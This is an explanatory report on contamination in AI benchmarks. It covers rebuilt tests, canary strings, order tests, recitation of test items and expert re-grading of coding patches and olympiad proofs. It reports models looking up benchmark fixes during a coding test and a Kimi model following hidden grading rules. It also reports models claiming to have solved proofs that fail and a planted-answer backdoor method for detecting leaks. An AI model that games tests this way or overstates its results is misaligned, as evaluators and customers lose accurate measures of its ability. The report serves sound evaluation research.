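The worry became more direct with language models, because developers train them on text from across the web, including published test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write more than 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K on features such as the number of steps in a solution and how well people solved the problems. People trying to pick out the new problem from among old ones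 did little better than chance.

The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points. Several model families, notably Phi and Mistral, dropped at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems tended to drop more (Spearman's rho of about 0.6), so memorisation probably explains part of the drops. Training on many problems in GSM8K's style could explain some of the rest. Even the models that dropped most could solve many of the new problems.

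### New versions of competition problems

Competition mathematics problems are much more expensive to write than school arithmetic problems. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2026) automates the work. For each original problem, GPT-5 writes a template with gaps for the quantities, a generator that picks valid values, and a program that computes the answer. Once the program reproduces the known answer from the original values, it can supply the answers to any number of new versions at almost no cost. In a toy problem about giving away apples, for instance, the names and numbers change but the solution is still a subtraction. Six auditors with science or engineering doctorates accepted all 220 competition-level items.

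Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on original questions from four sources and new versions of them. Two of the sources were the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

| Source | Original problems | Score on originals | Score on new versions | Change | Models that dropped |
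|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 points | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 points | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 points | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 points | 16 of 16 |

The baseline here is another benchmark rather than another group of models. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as the AIME, has circulated far less, and was rewritten in the same way. Subtracting its score drop from the AIME 2024 drop leaves 13.2 points, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to familiarity with the old problems. Eleven of the 100 rewritten Beyond-AIME items repeated the original, but excluding them only changes that benchmark's drop to 1.2 points. Scores on AIME 2025, which had been public for a year less, fell half as far as those on AIME 2024. The pattern was the same when other models wrote the new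 versions. The 2024 and 2025 drops were 12.8 and 6.9 points with Gemini 3 Pro, and 15.1 and 6.3 with Claude Opus 4.6.

The 13.2-point excess is the best recent evidence that familiarity inflates scores on a well-known test, but it is less precise than it looks. Cheng and colleagues calculated its interval, 9.9 to 16.4 points, from the variation between models, as if the 30 problems were fixed. If rewriting made a few of those problems harder, all 16 models' scores would drop together and the interval would not widen.

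The new numbers may well have made the problems harder. Contest setters choose numbers that allow a neat solution, and random replacements may not. In two failures that Cheng and colleagues describe, the model used a feature of the original solution that no longer applied to the new values. It might have memorized the original problem, or it might have made a mistake that any solver could make on a less convenient problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing this by rewriting problems published after every model's training had ended. If memorization caused the failures, scores should not fall when those problems are rewritten.

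For anyone choosing a model by its AIME 2024 score, changes in ranking matter more than the average drop. Scores on the old and new versions had a Spearman's rho of 0.81, but some models fell sharply. GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. MiniMax M2 lost 29.0 points, twice the average. It also had the largest drop on AIME 2025, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

### Altered coding tasks and new tasks from research papers

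MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, takes 89 tasks from a coding benchmark called DeepSWE and alters their requirements or starting code, for example by asking for lowercase filenames. The altered tasks have new solutions and tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks on two models, using the same harness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

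If the 89 tasks are treated as a random sample, the standard error of each drop is at most about 7 points. The drops are therefore probably real, but the 2.5-point difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to specific benchmarks. However, their comparison has neither a reference group nor a control benchmark, so the changes may have made the tasks harder for any model. The original tasks were also fairly free of contamination. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmark results, notes that people wrote the DeepSWE tasks from scratch and never merged them into the software projects concerned. A model would not have found the solutions in those projects' histories, although its developers could still have trained it on the benchmark or on similar tasks. Scores on altered tasks could drop because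 an agent recognises a task and overlooks a changed requirement, or because it reads every instruction carelessly. Customers would notice either fault, but the drop alone does not show which one caused it.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests that differ more from the originals. Every six months, its benchmark, ArxivRollBench, turns passages from new research papers into multiple-choice items. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or pick the passage that comes next. Liang and colleagues use each edition for one round of evaluation and then publish it. Their "rugged score" is the difference between a model's scores on public benchmarks and on the private test, divided by the average of the two. A model with 75% on the public test and 25% on the private one has a rugged score of 1, because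 the difference and the average are both 50.

Phi and Qwen models had the highest rugged scores, some above 1, which Liang and colleagues interpret as overestimation. But putting sentences in order is a different task from answering exam questions, and the procedure doesn't make the two equally difficult, so a model could have a high rugged score without having seen any of the public items.

The harness probably also lowered some private scores. It allowed only 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. On the computer-science items, Qwen3-14B ordered the sentences correctly 4.7% of the time, while the smaller Qwen3-8B did so 31.0% of the time. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the larger model was probably running out of tokens or giving answers in a form the grader did not recognise. Either problem would raise its rugged score. The benchmark's rankings are easier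 to trust because they correlated with Chatbot Arena's (Spearman correlations of 0.61 to 0.76).

### Models that certainly saw the test

A positive control is a case where the effect is known to be present, so it shows what a check should find. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) created one for contamination by training small models on the test items of HELM-lite, a public suite of ten benchmarks. A model with only 69 million parameters, trained on the exam questions in MMLU, scored 89.7% on them, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the public leaderboard. It scored below 3% on the other nine benchmarks.

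None of the commercial models in the fresh-test studies collapsed like this. After losing 14 points, the models in VeRA still solved 70% of the new AIME problems, so familiarity could explain only a small part of their scores.

The control is crude, though. Hasan and colleagues tested their models on different benchmarks, not on rebuilt versions of the ones used in training. A small model not trained on those tasks would do badly on them anyway. Three models trained on nine of the benchmarks scored exactly 0% on the tenth, a set of four-option questions where guessing would give 25%, so they had evidently not even learnt to answer in the right form.

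A more informative control would be to train a capable model on its ordinary data mixed with a few copies of the old test, then measure how far its score drops on a rebuilt version. Repeating this with different numbers of copies would show how much exposure to the old test a 5-point drop implies.

### Why some drops are large and others almost zero

GSM8K has circulated widely, yet the models in VeRA lost nothing on new versions of it. They may still have been trained on the originals, and some other models can reproduce GSM8K items word for word. But a model that can already solve nearly every problem gains little from memorized answers, so contamination can be extensive without inflating its score. Contamination should inflate scores most on problems that the model can't reliably solve and that appeared many times in its training data. The AIME papers fit that description, while Beyond-AIME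 is hard but has circulated less. GSM8K was harder for many models in 2024, which may be why the GSM1k study found drops that VeRA did not.

The size of a drop also depends on how much the new items differ from the old ones. VeRA changes the numbers and wording of a problem, GSM1k replaces the problem, MaxxBench changes what the task requires, and ArxivRollBench uses a different kind of task. The more the new items differ, the more of the drop can come from difficulty or format. The 13.2 points in VeRA can't be compared directly with the 13.3 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because only the VeRA figure has had an allowance for difficulty subtracted.

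A fresh test can also be too easy. Some benchmark makers keep only problems that strong models fail, and models fail some of those partly through bad luck. New problems written without that filter will be easier on average, which can hide a real drop in performance. Cheng and colleagues tried to write harder versions of AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems filtered this way, but average accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. They give the filtering as one likely reason.

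How much a drop in score matters depends on which models are being compared. Checkpoints from one training run have mostly learnt from the same data, so contamination will often inflate their scores by similar amounts and have little effect on their ranking. Models from different developers may have seen very different amounts of the test, so contamination can easily change which one a customer buys.

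### Keeping the test private

Test makers can avoid most of the problem of unequal difficulty by holding back some items from the start. If they write 1,000 items and keep a random 500 secret, the two halves are equally hard on average, a closer match than rebuilding the test several years later can achieve. If a model then scores much better on the published half, exposure is the likely reason.

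Truong and colleagues argue that a benchmark's content, including its questions, answers and scoring rules, should be private, but its design should be public. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American university admissions test, works this way, as do the face-recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST keeps its test images from the vendors but publishes its protocols and detailed results.

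Test questions are harder to keep secret with commercial language models. A tester usually reaches these models through an API, a connection to the developer's servers, and has to send each question in full. The developer can log the questions, which may then end up in a later model's training data. A private test set is therefore most trustworthy the first time a tester runs it on a developer's models. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, uses private datasets on its leaderboards to prevent overfitting. According to Truong and colleagues, its SEAL leaderboards also exclude models that may already have been exposed to the prompts through an API.

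Outsiders can't rerun the test, look for wrong answers in the key, or confirm that no model has seen the items. Truong and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest, because Scale AI both ranks models and supplies training data to developers. A client's model could benefit from training data that resembles the test, even if no test items had leaked.

Models can also look up answers during the test. In July 2026, Scale Labs reported that models such as Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 had started doing this on *SWE Atlas*, its coding benchmark built on public software projects. The models searched for the projects' own fixes using download tools, version histories and the source files of installed packages. Scale Labs changed the dataset to prevent this. A fresh coding test therefore needs a closed environment too. DeepSWE, for example, runs its agents without internet access.

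Leaderboards can allow some of the missing scrutiny without publishing live questions. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. Liang and colleagues allow more scrutiny by publishing each edition after its evaluation round, so anyone can inspect the questions and repeat the scoring. But those questions are then no longer private, so the next models need a new set.

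## What can canary strings and memorised test items prove?

A drop in score on fresh items is only indirect evidence of contamination. The evidence is more direct when a model outputs something it could only have learnt from the test files, such as the canary string that test makers put in them.

The first use of a canary is to filter training data. The task files of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, contain a unique string of hexadecimal digits, and discussions of the benchmark were meant to carry it too. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard every document that contains it. Many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench string in their own canaries, so filtering for it removes their files as well. The filter only works if developers run it, and it misses any copy of the questions posted without the string.

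Evaluators can also use a canary string as a detector. A string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model will not produce the right one by luck. If it reproduces the string, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it.

### Testing whether a model knows the string

The simplest test is to ask the model for the canary string, but the result can depend on the prompt's wording and on whether the chat interface can search the web. One tester had to repeat the test of Llama 3.1 405B on another website because the first interface had looked up the BIG-bench canary online. GPT-4o mini gave confused answers to questions about "BIG-BENCH" but usually recognised the benchmark when the tester wrote "BIG-bench".

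A more sensitive test needs access to the probabilities that the model assigns to text. The tester generates many random strings of the same form as the canary and ranks them together with the canary by probability. If the model was not trained on the canary, the canary is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If it ranks ahead of 1,000 random strings, the p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants codes in the data used to fine-tune models, uses both tests because the ranking can reveal a slight rise in a code's probability even when the model never writes the code out.

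Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned this ranking into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

In "The Secret Sharer", Carlini et al. added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small model's training text, then ranked all the nine-digit numbers that could have taken the number's place by the probability the model assigned them. The inserted number came first, so its exposure was log₂(10⁹), or 29.9 bits, the maximum for that format. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

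Exposure is a p-value on a logarithmic scale. A canary at rank r among N possible strings has a p-value of r/N and an exposure of −log₂(r/N), so 10 bits corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, interprets an exposure of 0 as no memorisation. Small positive values aren't evidence of memorisation either, because a canary that the model never saw has an exposure above 1 about half the time. The maximum exposure depends on how many strings the tester ranks, so high exposures from different studies are hard to compare.

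### What the BIG-bench canary has shown

Users have got GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and more recently Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. This does not prove that all these models trained on BIG-bench.

Dave Orr of Google replied that Google does not filter Gemini's training data by canary strings. It removes the text of benchmark questions whether or not a canary is present, which he considers stronger than filtering by canary. If the filter works as he describes, Gemini would still learn the string from blog posts and forum threads that quote it without any test questions. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge of the canary is therefore very weak evidence that it was trained on the test. However, Google's approach requires having the benchmark questions, while a canary can also protect a benchmark that Google doesn't know about.

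Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling, because Anthropic's public statements suggest that the company does filter by canary string but do not explain how the string got through.

Reproducing the BIG-bench canary string shows only that a model trained on some page containing it. That page may not have included any test items, and it may not even have been about BIG-bench, since other benchmarks have copied the string.

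A model's failure to reproduce a canary string proves even less. Someone may have copied the questions without the string, or a developer may have deleted the string and kept the rest of the page. The model may also have trained on the string without memorising it well enough to repeat it. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings and found that the models memorised an inserted canary to very different degrees. With one of the settings, nine copies in the training data were enough for the researchers to extract it.

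### Telling a public leak from a private one

The maintainers of a benchmark with both public and private items need to know which items have leaked. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tried to design a canary for this in *AgentFairBench*, which tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently according to their names. The benchmark has 48 public profiles and 36 private ones. The canary appears in the public code repository and on every private profile, but not on the public profiles, which serve as clean text for measuring false alarms.

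Morla and colleagues reason that a model that reproduces the canary may have trained on the public repository, which would be ordinary contamination. But if the model's developers never had access to the repository, the private profiles must have leaked.

Anyone who crawls the web can reach a public repository, so few developers could show that they had no access to it. A leak of the private items would be easier to prove with two canaries, one in the repository and another that appears only on those items. A model could reproduce the second string only if the private items had leaked.

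Morla and colleagues specify how their detector identifies a canary, which few benchmark makers do. It searches submitted results for the 28-character canary, first for an exact match and then allowing about four wrong characters. It flagged none of 528 clean strings, and the closest had a similarity of 0.308, far below the threshold of 0.85.

However, Morla and colleagues themselves call this canary "a tripwire, not a contamination test". Most of it is the benchmark's name and the word "canary", and only the last six characters are unpredictable. A model that guessed the readable part and filled in six random hexadecimal digits would get at least two digits right, enough to trigger the detector, about one time in 20. The submitted results also contain little more from the model than a yes-or-no decision and a score, so a model that had memorised the canary would have almost nowhere to write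 it. Maintainers would learn more by asking the model for the canary directly.

### Testing for memorised order

In most benchmarks, the order of the items works like a canary. A model that was not trained on a test has no information about which question follows question 211. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used item order to test for contamination without access to the training data.

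In the basic version, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole test in its published order, and then in many shuffled orders. If the published order is more probable than all of 100 shuffles, the p-value is 1/101. A lower p-value requires more shuffles, and the model has to process the whole test again for each one. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a more efficient version.

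1. Divide the test into about 50 blocks of neighbouring items.
2. Within each block, measure the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average over about 50 shuffles.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

They tried the test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten known test sets, most of them cut to about 1,000 items. It reliably detected sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. For one set the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The basic version of the test would have needed around 10¹¹ shuffles to reach a value that low. They found little evidence of contamination in four widely used public models.

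*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the same test to several models of about 7 billion parameters and flagged all but one. These results are harder to trust than those of Oren and colleagues, who shuffled the items before training to guarantee that the published order was arbitrary, as the test assumes. XQUAD, one of the benchmarks flagged in *MEGAVERSE*, has several questions about each passage. If the file lists those questions together, even a model that was never trained on them may assign the published order a higher probability than a random one.

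Order tests can also miss contamination. Shuffling the items before training, which is routine in fine-tuning, removes the evidence. The tests also require the model's probabilities for text that the user supplies, which many commercial APIs do not provide.

### Planting false answers

*DyePack* (2025) does not need the model's output probabilities. It plants a backdoor in the test, a hidden pattern that a model learns if it trains on the file.

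Suppose a test maker adds questions containing eight odd phrases, and for each phrase picks one of four answer options at random as the planted answer. A model that trained on the file may learn to choose the planted option when the phrase appears. Without that training, the chance of matching all eight planted answers is (1/4)⁸, or about 1 in 65,000. The check requires only the model's answers, so it works through any API, and it doesn't depend on the order of the training data.

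The method works only if the test maker plants the answers before publishing the test, so it can't be used on benchmarks that are already public. A developer who wants to cheat could also look for the planted questions and remove them, so a backdoor, like a canary, is better at catching accidental contamination than deliberate evasion.

### Models that recite the test

The strongest evidence of a leak is a model that writes out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin et al., November 2026) looked for this in four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions.

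In one experiment, each model was given a few solved examples and a benchmark question, as is usual when testing base models, but was made to keep writing after its answer. A base model will typically invent more questions in the same style, but some of these models wrote out the next questions in the real test. After one question from OpenBookQA, a test of basic science, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced 15 more items in the order of the test set, and 14 of them matched exactly. On the programming test HumanEval, it reproduced a typo, "examble", from one of the original problems.

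Qin and colleagues counted matches at three levels of strictness. The loosest requires the full question, the next also requires any answer options or accompanying passage, and the strictest also requires the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but rejected paraphrases. For HumanEval they required the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. Their main results use the strictest level.

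They then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by marking every leaked item wrong and keeping the total number of items the same. The table gives the share of items leaked on four of the 20 benchmarks and each model's average score over all 20.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA | Average score | Average Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
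| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE goes from first to last. It reproduced hundreds of complete questions with their answers, which is very hard to explain unless the test items were in its training data.

Matching can produce false alarms when a benchmark's items resemble one another. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. Matching flagged 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models, and Qin and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of leakage. Their Anti-Hack average still deducts those items, which accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek's model loses.

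### Does zero credit over-correct?

Marking a leaked item wrong assumes that the model would have failed it without the leak, which is implausible for an easy test. ERNIE solved all six HumanEval problems that it had not recited, but its Anti-Hack score is 3.66%, the highest possible under this rule with 96.3% of the problems leaked.

The published scores and leakage rates are enough to work out how ERNIE did on the two groups of items separately.

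| Benchmark | ERNIE's original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

On the first three benchmarks, ERNIE did almost as well on items it had not recited, so the leak probably added little to its already high scores. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, however, its accuracy was 26 points higher on the leaked items. It scored 50% on the others, about what the other three models scored on the whole test, so its lead on GPQA may come entirely from the leak. The leaked questions could also have been easier, which Qin and colleagues could check by scoring the other three models on the same two groups of questions.

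Dropping the leaked items and averaging over the rest, instead of giving them zero credit, lowers ERNIE's overall average only to about 84 and leaves it in first place by about 4 points. Its move from first to last therefore results mainly from the zero-credit rule.

Dropping the leaked items probably corrects too little, however. A model may have trained on items it did not reproduce, so the remaining items aren't necessarily clean. The strict matching rule also misses some obvious cases. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced the questions for 98.8% of HumanEval+ but the full reference solution for only 6.1%, so its Anti-Hack score there is still 78.7%. If matching the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's average Anti-Hack score over the 20 benchmarks falls further, to 60.93.

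The recitations show that ERNIE's training data contained much of these tests, but how much this inflated its scores is very uncertain. Someone choosing between these base models should treat ERNIE's lead as unproven and compare all four on rebuilt tests.

### Rules that the model was never given

An agent's behaviour can also reveal that it has seen a test's hidden grading rules. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task to complete on the command line, then checks the result with tests the agent can't see. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a report by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 treated rules from those hidden tests as part of its instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 still followed the rule.

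Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using an automatic judge to find hidden rules that appeared in a model's output but had not been given to it. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro output such a rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 on 1. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning in a way that led it to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro output hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6.

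K3.1 Pro could have guessed some of these rules. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It might have known these anyway, because music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice. Kimi K3's results suggest how often guessing or judge errors produce a match, and K3.1 Pro's match rates are far higher.

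A more convincing case comes from a task about measuring radioactivity in food. K3.1 Pro considered adding a step to its calculation for a physical reason, but left it out on the grounds that its instructions forbade it. The task contained no such instruction, and the hidden test accepted the answer without the step. Careless reading could explain a lower score on MaxxBench, but not why a model would follow a specific rule that wasn't in the task.

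*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that Moonshot trained the existing model further. The two models therefore share their earlier training, and K3.1 Pro most likely learnt the rules during the later stage. It could have done so by trial and error, without reading the test files, if Moonshot trained it on these tasks and rewarded it for passing the hidden tests.

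Models with a common origin can thus differ in how much of a test they have seen. A developer who compares checkpoints from before and after such a stage can't assume that contamination raises all their scores equally. The later checkpoint may score higher on the benchmark even if it is no better at other work.

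## What do experts find when they re-grade successes?

A model can score well on problems it has never seen and still produce work that nobody would use. Testing it on new problems doesn't reveal this metric mismatch, because the same script grades the old and new problems. Developers can look for the mismatch by asking experts to re-grade work that the script has graded.

A sound audit has four steps.

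1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the proxy passed and another of those it failed.
2. Remove anything that identifies who or what produced each output, and mix in human work already known to be good. The share of this work that the experts reject shows how strict or erratic they are.
3. Ask for a verdict on each output and, for each rejection, a main reason from a list written in advance. If a repair doesn't work, the script's tests are too weak. If it works but is badly written, it fails on something the script never checked.
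4. Combine the verdicts into a corrected score, p × a + (1 − p) × b, where p is the share of outputs that the proxy passed, a is the share of those passes that experts accept, and b is the share of failures that they accept.

Suppose the script passes 70% of a checkpoint's repairs, and engineers accept 83% of the passes and 10% of the failures. The corrected score is 0.70 × 0.83 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 61%. If the engineers had checked only the passes, they would have reported 58%. Checking only the passes can lower a score but never raise it, because the engineers don't see good repairs that the script rejected.

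### Patches that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that automatically grades each patch (a proposed code change) by running the project's tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three repositories account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest).

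METR did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from, and it included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They judged about 85% of the 47 to be at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches.

METR adjusted the results by dividing each score by the score of the human patches, which was 100% with the automated grader and 68% with the maintainers. It reports an average gap between grader and maintainers of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after. Those two gaps imply the approximate averages in this table.

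| | Automated grader | Maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches, unadjusted | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| AI patches, relative to human patches | 57.6% | 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4% | 24.2 points |

After the adjustment, maintainers would accept about 58% of the AI patches that passed the tests. In its summary, METR says roughly half would not be merged.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad patches, the adjusted score is too high. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty.

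The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not fix the issue, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for instance because they ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. On many issues where earlier models' patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches passed and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

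These differences matter to someone choosing a model. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 60, 61 and 63 passing patches in the sample, so their test results were nearly the same, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might have fixed many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised human patches already in their code. The study covers part of one benchmark with one harness, and its newest model dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

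The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. After the adjustment, it widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, it widened by 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn it appeared to narrow. The gap could widen even if passing patches aren't getting worse. If maintainers always reject the same share of them, the gap in points grows as more patches pass. METR's figures imply that automated scores rose by about 28 points a year, which at a constant rejection rate of 42% would alone widen the gap by about 12 points a year.

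### Good patches that failed the tests

METR's main figures count every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found one issue (3.7%) where the grader had rejected valid work. If maintainers would accept 3.7% of all failed patches, the unadjusted gap would shrink by only 1.6 points. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and with 27 issues the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would shrink the gap by about 8 points.

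An audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found far more faulty tests. It covered 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59% of the problems had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI explains in a separate post on coding benchmarks that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well.

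The two results measure different things. OpenAI counted the problems with faulty tests among those a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. METR counted good patches that had failed, which is a different measure because a bad patch can also fail a faulty test. Still, the faulty problems OpenAI found make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score at most 84%, and all its failures would be on problems with faulty tests. Including failures in an audit therefore becomes more important as models improve.

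### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics has a similar problem, because a script can check a final number but not the argument behind it. By early 2025, the leading models matched top human contestants in competitions that ask only for final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models four times on each of the six problems from that year's US olympiad, which requires full proofs. Two experts independently graded each attempt out of seven, using a marking scheme. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 averaged 2 points or less.

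The models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem. The experts recorded the first error in each failed proof, most often a faulty or unjustified logical step. Some models' proofs also called crucial steps trivial or assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold.

Petrov and colleagues then gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and asked them to grade the same proofs. Two of the three graders overrated the work by a factor of up to 22. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows which of the 11 models each grader would have picked and the selection regret measured by the experts' scores.

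| Grader | Model with its highest score | Grader's score | Experts' score | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 15.9 | 8.0 | 4.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 | o4-mini | 23.3 | 8.0 | 4.6 points |
| o3-mini | QwQ | 23.8 | 1.2 | 11.4 points |

The model that o3-mini graded highest, QwQ, received almost no points from the experts. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's simpler proofs were easier for the grader to follow. The regret of 4.6 points is less certain, since six problems are too few to rank the top four models. Those four were also added after the initial grading, and their proofs were not fully anonymous to the experts.

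Models have become much better since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a score of 98% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 US olympiad. A jury of models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one because model graders can favour some models over others. For another contest, the Miklós Schweitzer competition, the organisers let the researchers enter a set of model-written solutions so that the jury could grade them alongside human work without knowing which was which.

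Few developers can afford to have experts read every proof during selection. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) studies when a model can replace the experts. It introduces ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that five experts scored from 0 to 7. The proofs came from three models, each answering the same 145 competition problems. A model drafted the marking schemes, but the experts could give credit for valid approaches not covered by the schemes. When two or more experts scored the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

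All six model graders tested gave scores that were too high when they were given only the problem and the proof. The average excess ranged from 0.9 points for o3 to 2.6 for GPT-4o. With a reference solution and the marking scheme, o3's average excess fell to almost zero, although its individual scores were still off by about a point. Without these aids, o3 overrated the worst proofs most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many.

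Ma and colleagues also tested selection directly. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored all 464. Different graders then picked one proof per problem.

- A grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect picked proofs worth 2.48 points on average.
- ProofGrader, which takes the median of five o3 gradings made with the reference solution and marking scheme, picked proofs worth 4.14.
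- Choosing by the experts' own scores gave 4.62.

The selection regret was therefore 2.14 points for the simple grader and 0.48 for ProofGrader. Even 0.48 is probably too high, because it is measured against 4.62, the average of the highest of 16 expert scores. Experts make errors too, so the winner's curse inflates that average. On the other hand, ProofGrader had the experts' marking scheme and a worked solution, and a developer with new problems may have neither.

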